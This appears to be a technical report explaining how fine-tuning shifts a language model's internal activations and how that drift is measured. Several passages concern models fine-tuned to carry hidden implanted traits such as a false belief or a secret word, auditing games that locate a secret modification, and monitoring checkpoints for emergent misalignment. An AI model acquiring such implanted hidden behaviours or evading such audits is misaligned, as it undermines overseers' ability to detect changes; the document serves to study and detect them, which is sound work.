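# How Fine-Tuning Changes a Language Model's Internal Representations, and How the Change Is Measured

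## What does it mean for a model's representations to drift?

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on new data after pretraining, the much longer first round of training that teaches it to predict text. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant or to teach it a specialised task. The extra training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so the model computes different internal vectors from the same text. This change in the vectors is called representation drift. Interpretability researchers, who study what the vectors encode, want to know how large the drift is and how much of it their methods can detect.

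### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token starts as a vector from a lookup table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer updates them.

Every layer has two parts. The attention module carries information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up evidence from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there, and the running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write this out as a recursion. If hₗ is the residual stream for one token after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ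 are the outputs of that layer's attention module and MLP, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

and, working back to the lookup table,

hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₗ + mₗ).

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector hₗ is an activation, and its length depends on the model. In Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, each activation contains 1,152 numbers.

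### Kinds of fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of the desired output, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each next token in them. The objective is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. *Chat-tuning*, the step that produces an assistant, is typically supervised fine-tuning on conversations, according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

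Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better reply labelled. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scorer assigns each a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human judgements, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Developers often apply several of these methods in sequence.

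LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which weights are trained and can be used with any of these objectives. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, a tall thin B and a short wide A, so that the layer uses W + BA. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The activations can still change along many directions by the final layer, because the effect of a low-rank change in an early layer passes through every nonlinear step after it.

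In this literature, "base model" means the model from which a new round of fine-tuning starts, even if that model has already been fine-tuned. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, uses the term for Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already tuned to follow instructions. The term has the same meaning here.

### The activation difference

To measure drift, researchers feed the same text to the base model and the fine-tuned model, and record the activations at the same layer and token. Writing h for the base model's vector and h′ for the fine-tuned model's, the activation difference is

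δ = h′ − h.

Both models have to process the same text. If each generated its own reply, they would soon be processing different words, and δ would combine the change in the model with the change in its input.

Because the residual stream is a sum, δ at layer l equals the change in the lookup vector plus the changes in the outputs of all attention modules and MLPs up to that point. A layer can contribute to δ even if its own weights have not changed, because its input has. A large difference at layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning substantially changed that layer's weights.

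The subtraction may not mean anything, because the coordinates of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Everything that enters or leaves the stream passes through a weight matrix, so one can rotate the stream, fold the opposite rotation into those matrices, and have exactly the same model in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, on a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step treats all coordinates alike. The rotation barely changed the model's loss, which had been about 3.02.

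Consider comparing the original model with its rotated copy. In a space of a thousand dimensions, a random rotation turns a vector almost at right angles to itself, so δ would be about 1.4 times as long as h. By that measure the two models look unrelated, although they compute the same function. A similar problem arises with two models trained separately from random starting weights, because there is no reason to expect the 300th coordinate in one to match the 300th in the other. This is so even though trained models favour some coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found extreme values concentrated in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer, and tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimiser, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately.

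Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the second model starts from the weights of the first, so δ is zero everywhere before the first training step. Each step then moves the weights a little, and the training objective does not push the model towards a pure rotation, because that would not lower the loss. This is a good reason to trust the subtraction over a short fine-tune, but a weaker one over a long training run. Barez and colleagues warn that different checkpoints of a run may occupy different bases, in which case a feature found at one checkpoint can't be assumed to have a counterpart at another. They also describe an experiment in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training several times from one checkpoint, with different random noise each time. When the checkpoint came early in training, the copies could end in separate regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher loss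 between them. Most fine-tuning resembles the case of a late checkpoint, where the copies tended to finish in the same region.

### Sparse autoencoders

The coordinate-by-coordinate difference between two vectors is hard to interpret because a single coordinate usually responds to many unrelated things. The standard explanation, still a hypothesis, is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Only a few features are present on any one token, so the overlaps do limited harm.

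A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network meant to recover those directions. It is trained on a large sample of activations from one place in the model, and it has three stages.

- The encoder computes a score for each latent: s = Eh + b, where E is a matrix and b a vector of offsets.
- A sparsity rule sets most scores to zero and yields the latent activations z. TopK keeps the k largest scores. JumpReLU keeps each score that exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. An older design keeps all positive scores and adds a penalty on the sum of z to the training loss, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain.
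- The decoder rebuilds the activation: ĥ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction per latent, and c is a constant vector.

The reconstruction error is e = h − ĥ. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared length of e small. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has coordinates. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on activations with 512 coordinates, and by default allowed 32 latents to be active at a time.

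In a two-dimensional toy example, the dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each latent by its dot product with the activation, with no offsets, and TopK keeps only the highest-scoring one. If the base model produces the activation h = (3.4, 3.7), the scores are 3.4, 3.7 and 5.0, so TopK keeps the third latent and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error is (0.4, −0.3), whose squared length is 0.25.

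Now we fine-tune the model and keep the SAE fixed. If the activation moves to (4.0, 4.5), the third latent rises from 5 to 6 and the error stays the same, so the latents capture the whole change. If it moves to (4.2, 3.1), the scores become 4.2, 3.1 and 5.0. The third latent is still the largest at 5, so the reconstruction is still (3, 4). Here δ is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1 as in the first case, but the latents don't change. The entire change goes into the error, whose squared length is now 2.25.

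### How good is a reconstruction?

Two measures recur throughout the literature. The first is unexplained variance, often called the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is the sum of the squared lengths of the errors over a sample of tokens, divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An FVU of zero means a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the mean activation. Without the division, the squared error would mostly reflect the fact that activations grow longer in later layers.

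The second measure is the rise in next-token loss after splicing. The experimenter runs the model on ordinary text, replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Next-token loss is the average negative log of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities has halved.

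The two measures can disagree badly. Lawson and colleagues report both for SAEs that share one dictionary across all layers of a model. For GPT-2 small, the unexplained variance was 0.093 and the loss rose by 0.759. For Llama 3.2 3B, the unexplained variance was more than three times as high, at 0.299, but the loss rose by only 0.347. Models differ in how much they depend on what the dictionary leaves out, so even a small error can omit something important. Neither measure tests whether people can interpret the latents.

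### Where the terms come from

The wider study of how two models differ is called *model diffing*. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018. The analogy is with software, where a reviewer reads only the lines that changed since the last version. A literal diff of two neural networks' weights would consist of millions or billions of small numerical changes, which nobody can read. An early written definition therefore describes model diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts and abstractions. It appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) of the thinking of the Clarity team's leader. Some recent usage is narrower. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for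 example, describes model diffing as comparing recovered features across checkpoints.

The phrase "representation drift caused by fine-tuning" appears in a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned version. Researchers use different formulas for drift. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures it as the average cosine distance between activations before and after training. *Exploring Continual Fine-Tuning for Enhancing Language Ability in Large Language Model* (2024) uses the norm of the difference between two matrices, one for each phase of training, so its norms are not on the same scale as the 2026 paper's percentages.

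Some authors also use "drift" for changes across the layers of a single model, with no fine-tuning involved. Lawson and colleagues have a section headed "Representation drift" about how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next. Lindsey and colleagues write of "feature drift" when a feature's direction changes as it passes up through the layers. In this report, drift always means a change between two training checkpoints, on the same input and at the same layer.

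### What depends on the answer

Drift matters in practice because interpretability tools built for the original model may not work on the fine-tuned one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of computation to train, and people then spend more effort working out what its features respond to. Developers fine-tune constantly, and if each fine-tune invalidated the SAE, people would have to repeat all of that work. Retraining from scratch also makes it hard to compare features before and after fine-tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half their features, so a new SAE would differ from the old one even if the model had hardly changed.

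Updating the old SAE takes less compute, but it may restore less than you would expect from the reconstruction figures. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied five generations of a model trained on its predecessors' output, and fine-tuned the original SAE on each generation. Reconstruction largely recovered. The full set of latents still contained the information needed for test tasks, but that information was less concentrated in individual latents, which are what people label and inspect.

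Drift also matters for safety, because a developer who fine-tunes a model would like to know what else changed besides the intended behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues note that, according to many theoretical arguments, fine-tuned models pose the greater risk, especially those trained with reinforcement learning. Hubinger's post describes the Clarity team's "auditing game" as a test of readiness. In the game, one researcher secretly modifies a network, and another must identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

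Drift might also serve as a warning during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that pick up broadly harmful behaviour from training on a narrow task. The method averages a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, subtracts the average from before training, and uses the difference to predict how misaligned the model has become. It needs no harmful prompts, but the predictor must be fitted on other checkpoints with known misalignment scores.

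Others look for the responsible directions after fine-tuning. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each deliberately fine-tuned to have a peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact or a secret word to be guessed. They used a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the original and fine-tuned models at once, and report that it reliably isolated directions that cause the behaviour. Because the peculiarities were known in advance, the results could be checked, but the task was also easier than an audit in which nobody knows whether there is anything to find.

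## How is the change between two versions of a model measured?

### Length and angle

The simplest measure of drift is the length of the activation difference relative to the activation it started from:

‖δ‖ / ‖h‖.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing by this length makes layers comparable. A ratio of 0.3 means that fine-tuning moved the activation by 30% of its length, but it does not give the direction of the move.

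Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two activations:

cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The cosine equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A change in length alone doesn't affect it. If fine-tuning doubled every coordinate of h, the cosine would still be 1, although the change δ would be as long as h.

For vectors of equal length, the two measures carry the same information:

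‖δ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖² − 2 h · h′ = 2(1 − cos(h, h′)) ‖h‖².

Two activations with a cosine of 0.96 can still differ substantially. If they have the same length, the squared length of their difference δ is 2(1 − 0.96) = 8% of the activation's squared length, so δ is √0.08, or about 28%, as long as the activation.

The token vectors in a layer often share a large common component, their mean μ. A centred cosine subtracts each model's own mean first and compares h − μ with h′ − μ′. Suppose the uncentred cosine is 0.96, which for vectors of equal length means that the squared change is 2(1 − 0.96) = 8% of the squared length. If the mean carries 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning changes only the rest, the change is 80% of the remaining part's squared length. Solving 2(1 − c) = 0.8 then gives a centred cosine of 0.60. Both values correctly describe the same fine-tune, so a cosine is hard to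 interpret unless the researcher states whether the data were centred.

Centring can, however, hide a shift shared by all tokens. If fine-tuning adds the same vector u to every token, as some narrow fine-tunes roughly do, then μ′ = μ + u and the centred cosine is exactly 1. The results therefore need to include the length of μ′ − μ as well.

### A few very large coordinates

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for random pairs of tokens in four early language models. In layer 11 of XLNet, one of these models, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed 99.6% of the average similarity. In the final layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Cosines computed without that coordinate explained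 only 3% of the variation in the original cosines.

Newer models similarly have a few coordinates with unusually large values. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) say a model has "massive activations" if its largest coordinate exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They found such coordinates in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, among others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) located them in very few fixed coordinates (numbers 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B), at the starting token and, in some models, at punctuation and words such as "and" and "of". In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace them to one input coordinate of a particular MLP, whose position is fixed for each model.

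For example, a vector might have one coordinate of 1,000 and 1,151 coordinates of size 1. Reversing the sign of all the small coordinates reverses everything the vector encoded outside the large one, but the cosine between the original and changed vectors is still 0.998.

Averaging over tokens can go wrong in the same way. If only one token in a hundred has such a large coordinate, that token supplies about 90% of the total squared length. Dividing the summed squared length of δ by the summed squared length of h then gives a ratio that mostly reflects that token. It is safer to compute the ratio for each token before averaging, and to leave out the starting token or report it separately.

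Centring removes a large coordinate only if its value is the same on every token. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation across tokens. In their models, this brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. When comparing checkpoints, the base model's mean and standard deviation should be used for both, since standardising each checkpoint separately would hide any shift or rescaling from fine-tuning. Standardising can also enlarge trivial changes, because it gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that barely vary.

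### Centred kernel alignment

Many papers report centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the relations among tokens instead of the vectors themselves. Let X be a matrix whose rows are the base model's activations for n tokens, and Y the same for the fine-tuned model, with each column's mean already subtracted. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is

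CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is also equal to the sum, over all pairs of tokens, of the pair's dot product in one model times its dot product in the other. CKA is therefore high when tokens that are close together in the first model are also close together in the second.

A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity. If Y = XQ, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The table of dot products is unchanged, so the CKA between X and Y is exactly 1. Adding a constant vector to every token also leaves CKA at 1, because the centring step subtracts it.

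A sparse autoencoder would no longer reconstruct activations well after such a rotation, because its encoder scores them against fixed directions. The toy dictionary from the previous section had directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and it reconstructed the activation (3.4, 3.7) with a squared error of 0.25. A quarter turn of the whole space takes that activation to (−3.7, 3.4). The scores become −3.7, 3.4 and 0.5, so TopK keeps the second latent and the reconstruction is (0, 3.4). The squared error rises to 13.7, more than half the squared length of the activation. A CKA close to 1 is therefore not evidence that an old SAE still works.

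Kornblith and colleagues wanted this invariance because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose coordinates do not correspond. They argued against ignoring every invertible linear map, because a measure that did so would give the same score for all full-rank data once the vectors had at least as many coordinates as there were examples. But a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, so a rotation between the two is a real change worth detecting.

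Orthogonal Procrustes distance makes the rotation explicit. It finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings one set of activations closest to the other, and reports the squared distance that remains:

min over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖².

Comparing this with ‖Y − X‖², where nothing is rotated, shows how much of the drift a single rotation could account for.

CKA is also very sensitive to outliers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves a formula for the limit CKA approaches when two sets of activations are identical except for one point, which moves ever further away in one set. With 10,000 tokens, a typical starting position for the point and variance spread over about 100 directions, the limit is roughly 0.001. An extreme outlier that is identical in both sets instead pushes CKA towards 1, whatever happens to the other tokens. Starting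 tokens with massive activations can have either effect. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes using only the ranking of similarities, which limits the influence of a small fraction of displaced points. Its robustness test keeps 98% of the points identical, so a good measure should stay close to 1.

Even without outliers, CKA mostly reflects the directions of largest variance. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those of smallest variance. They counted the change as detectable once its score exceeded the score between two models trained from different random seeds. CKA reached this threshold only after they deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment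 classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance reached its own threshold at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

Procrustes seems only slightly better than CKA as a default. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, cites another study in which the two tracked behaviour about equally well in image models, and both did better than an older family of measures based on canonical correlations.

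### How many directions does the change use?

The measures so far compress the drift into one number. To see its shape, researchers stack the vectors δ for n tokens as the rows of a matrix Δ and compute its singular value decomposition,

Δ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in activation space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how much of the drift lies along each direction, and σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² is the share of the drift's total squared length along direction i. If every token moved by the same vector, the first direction would account for 100% of the total.

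Effective rank summarises how many directions matter. One common definition is the participation ratio, which Davari and colleagues apply to the variances of activations. For Δ it becomes

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

Ten directions with equal shares have a participation ratio of 10. If one direction carries 90% of the squared length and a hundred others carry 0.1% each, the participation ratio is about 1.2, but covering 99% of the squared length takes 91 directions. A researcher could defensibly report either that the change has rank one or that it needs 91 directions, so an effective rank should be reported with its definition. It also matters whether the researcher centred Δ first, because the dominant direction in this example may only be a constant offset. The decomposition ranks directions by size rather than by their effect on behaviour, so a direction that carries 0.1% of the squared length could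 still be the one that alters the model's behaviour.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a known property, such as whether a sentence is positive, from a model's activations. Researchers can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model, which tests whether the property still lies along the same direction. They can also train a new probe on the fine-tuned model. This tests only whether the information is still there in linear form, and in principle an invertible linear change of the space doesn't affect the new probe's accuracy.

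Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the information. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained fresh probes on two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after later reinforcement learning. The probes predicted the carry digits in addition problems about equally well in both. Yet written reasoning from the later checkpoint led to more accurate answers, even when Dalton gave it to the earlier one, so the checkpoints differed in an important way.

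Dalton then tried to change the carry by editing the model's activations. Steering along the probes' directions did not reliably alter the right digit. Copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry, for the eight tokens before the relevant calculation, never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. A more complex method that learns which part of the activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases for the earlier checkpoint and 12.5% for the later one. The model may store carries in a distributed or non-linear form, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places. In either case, high probe accuracy did not establish what the model computed the digits from.

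### Measuring the effect on the output

To find out whether a change matters, one has to intervene on it. The usual method is patching, and it works as follows.

1. Run both models on the same text and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run the base model again, but replace its activation h at that layer with the fine-tuned model's h′, for one token or for all of them.
3. Let the base model's remaining layers compute the output from the replacement.
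4. Compare the new prediction Q for the next token with the original prediction P, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Researchers can also patch only part of δ, for instance the part that a dictionary reconstructs, to compare the effects of the parts.

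Patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model for every token at one layer creates a hybrid of the fine-tuned model's lower layers and the base model's upper layers. Those upper layers were never trained on such input, so they may not respond to a new direction that the fine-tuned model's upper layers have learned to use. Patching the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model is therefore a useful second test. The result also depends on the text. If the fine-tuned model misbehaves only after a certain phrase, patching may show no effect on text without that phrase. The divergence measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they got better or worse.

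Measurements of this kind often disagree with measurements of size. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the output diverged. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the output. This can happen because the next layer multiplies an activation by its weights. As Davari and colleagues point out, a shift at right angles to all of those weight vectors has no effect on that layer, however large the shift is.

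Owen and colleagues found that models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. They set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and measured perplexity, the exponential of next-token loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B. Replacing the values with their average left perplexity unchanged in the Llama model and almost unchanged in the Gemma model. This suggests that even the Llama model depended on the large values being present, but hardly on how they varied between texts.

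Small changes can also have large effects. When Ding and colleagues deleted the directions with the least variance, the classifier still lost much of its accuracy. In a language model, a short δ can change an answer when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable. Measurements of size and effect therefore cannot replace each other.

### Controls

A figure such as "δ is 28% as long as h" or "the patch causes a divergence of 0.2" means little without at least two comparisons.

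As a control for an intervention, the experimenter adds to h a random vector of the same length as δ and measures the divergence again. If this divergence is about as large as the one from δ, the experiment shows that the model is sensitive to disturbance but gives no evidence that the particular direction of δ matters. A uniformly random vector is a fairly weak control, because most of it will fall in directions where activations rarely vary. Shuffling the real δ vectors among tokens is a stricter control, since it preserves their typical directions and breaks only the match between each change and its token.

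To judge the size of a change, researchers fine-tune the same base model again on the same data, using a new random seed to reorder it. They then measure how far apart the two fine-tuned models are. If the two differ from each other nearly as much as from the base model, much of the change is random variation between training runs.

Ding and colleagues checked the measures against behaviour. They collected a set of models, chose one as a reference, and computed how well each model's measured distance from the reference predicted its difference in accuracy. Procrustes distance did consistently well on some tasks, but no measure did significantly better than chance on one set of tests of accuracy on data unlike the training data. Models trained from different seeds can also differ in this kind of accuracy, so the gap between two seeds should not be treated as harmless noise.

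When a claim is about what a model learned from fine-tuning, it helps to add a third comparison, with another version fine-tuned on the same amount of data in the same format but without the content in question.

### Forgetting facts: how far, and how rearranged?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026) combines several of these measures and controls. It starts from an earlier finding that models that learn new facts during fine-tuning begin to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right.

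The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. They tested it on held-out questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these questions peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

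Self-distillation protected the old facts. The model first trained for one epoch on known facts, and a copy of it was frozen. Training then continued on known and new facts, with a penalty for predictions that diverged from the frozen copy's. Held-out accuracy fell by only 2 points from its peak, and the model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under standard fine-tuning. Training only the attention modules also protected the old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

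To find the cause, the researchers invented place names and assigned each to a country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With 10,000 new facts, held-out accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the recombined names and 2.1 for the identifiers. It fell by 3.8 and 7.2 points for two intermediate kinds of name. The losses were larger for kinds of name that the base model already represented as more similar to real cities, measured by cosine similarity. With a million facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for the recombined names and about 4 for the identifiers.

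The researchers then measured how the model's representations of the held-out places changed, using the activation at the last token of each name in layer 14 of 28. Their first measure is the average of 1 − cos(h, h′), which rose to about 5% in the first epoch in every condition. It then rose to about 11% for name-like places under standard fine-tuning, but stayed near 5% for name-like places under self-distillation and for random identifiers. If the activations' lengths did not change, 11% corresponds to a δ of about 47% of the activation's length, and 5% to about 32%.

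The run with identifiers is a useful control because it has the same format, number of facts and training objective. The first 5% can therefore reasonably be attributed to learning the task, and only the remainder is associated with the extra forgetting.

The second measure concerns rearrangement. For every pair of held-out places x and y, it takes the absolute change in their similarity,

|cos(h′(x), h′(y)) − cos(h(x), h(y))|,

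and averages over pairs. If all the places rotated together, each could move a long way while this stayed at zero. The table gives both measures and four others from the same experiment, all for name-like places.

| Measure | Standard fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of held-out places | about 11% | about 5% |
| Rearrangement among held-out places | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Change in similarity between held-out and new places | −0.09 | about 0 |
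| Top answer candidates that new and held-out places share (45% at the start) | 17% | 36% |
| Rank agreement of answers for new places with the original model's for held-out ones (0.32 at the start) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between those answer distributions | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The study concludes that the held-out places reorganised and did not just shift as a block. The second measure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it uses uncentred activations. Adding one constant vector to every place changes the cosines between them, even though their relative positions stay the same. An offset at right angles to all the places, and large enough to cause 11% movement, would raise a pair's cosine from 0.70 to 0.76, a change almost as large as the one reported. This offset can't be the full explanation, because it would also have brought the held-out places closer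 to the new ones, and they moved apart. But an offset that cancelled part of the places' common mean could have lowered both similarities. Repeating the calculation with centred activations would help to distinguish reorganisation from a shared shift.

The six measures also aren't six independent confirmations of interference between similar places. The study interprets the rise in rank agreement as the two groups of answers converging and the fall in shared candidates as the groups separating, yet it counts both as evidence of interference.

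Interventions on training provide stronger evidence. A penalty on weight movement, with gradients matched in size to those of self-distillation, left forgetting near 10 points, so limiting weight movement in general was not enough. Restricting the self-distillation penalty to the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy assigned the highest probability worked almost as well as the full version, with about 3 points of forgetting. With 76 random tokens, forgetting was again about 10 points. These experiments tie forgetting to the model's predictions about plausible answers, but they do not show that the movement at layer 14 caused it. Testing that would require patching the old activations back in and seeing whether the answers returned.

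In a simple mathematical model of why overlap matters, the network stores facts in a matrix W that turns the vector k for a place into scores for countries. One training step on a new place adds a multiple of that place's vector to each row of W. This changes an old place's scores in proportion to the dot product k(new) · k(old), which is large for Bergadena and Milan and small for an identifier and Milan. The network forgets an old fact once the accumulated changes exceed the right answer's original lead.

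The same disturbance can make the model get a fact with a small margin wrong while leaving it right about one with a large margin. The researchers also tested facts that the original model had got right under only some phrasings of the prompt, which presumably had smaller margins. In the main experiment, which used real questions, accuracy on these facts fell by about 21 points from its level before training under standard fine-tuning, compared with 13 points for the reliably known facts.

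## How large is the change, and where does it sit?

The 11% movement of place names in Qwen 2.5-1.5B was measured at one layer and one token position, after one training method. Changing any of these could have given a very different figure. The weight changes that cause the movement can be tiny.

### Most weights barely move

In 2020, Radiya-Dixit and Wang reported that fine-tuned versions of BERT lie close to the original model in weight space, and that training only the most critical layers gave good results. Soon afterwards, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer measured how many free numbers fine-tuning needs. They wrote the new weights as

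θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the original weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short vector, the only part they trained. With 200 numbers in z, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with hundreds of millions of weights, reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a paraphrase task. So a good solution exists within a random 200-dimensional slice through the original weights. But ordinary fine-tuning has no reason to stay in that slice.

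In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of ordinary training and counted the weights that had stayed the same. After reinforcement learning, in which they include preference-based methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

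Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers. The average rank of the changes was above 99% of the maximum, unlike in LoRA, where the rank is low by construction. But rank is the number of non-zero singular values, however small, so a few directions could still account for most of the change.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The resulting models performed slightly better than those trained without freezing, with average accuracy rising from 40.3% to 41.9% for DPO and from 69.8% to 72.2% for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method. With either method, every weight agreed to within 0.0001 between the two versions. However, many weights may also be that close to their values before training, because at the learning rate of 0.0000005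 used here, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. The accuracy results are better evidence that training did not need to change the frozen weights.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar figures, with 70% to 95% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. It adds little independent support because it uses mostly the same public model families.

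### Is the sparsity an effect of rounding?

The checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.00006. The Adam optimiser rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so at a learning rate of 0.0000005, it would take about 120 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

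The same arithmetic may explain an exception that Mukherjee and colleagues noticed, which is that the scale parameters of the normalisation layers hardly ever changed. These parameters usually start at 1, where the gap to the next representable number is about 0.008, so a visible change would need nearly 8,000 such steps.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the explanation in *RL's Razor* by repeating their reinforcement learning runs in float32, a format with much finer spacing between representable values. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared.

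The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so the rule misses some real changes. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for another, but it barely changed for a third (68.5% to 68.1%).

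*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted unchanged weights again, using a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. For bfloat16, this amounts to checking whether the stored bits are identical. It found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore still leaves more weights unchanged under the better count, although many models changed more than the earlier figures suggested. After long training on mixed data, two checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model had only 38% and 36% of their weights unchanged. Three other checkpoints from the same starting model, trained on maths or code alone, had 46% to 54% unchanged.

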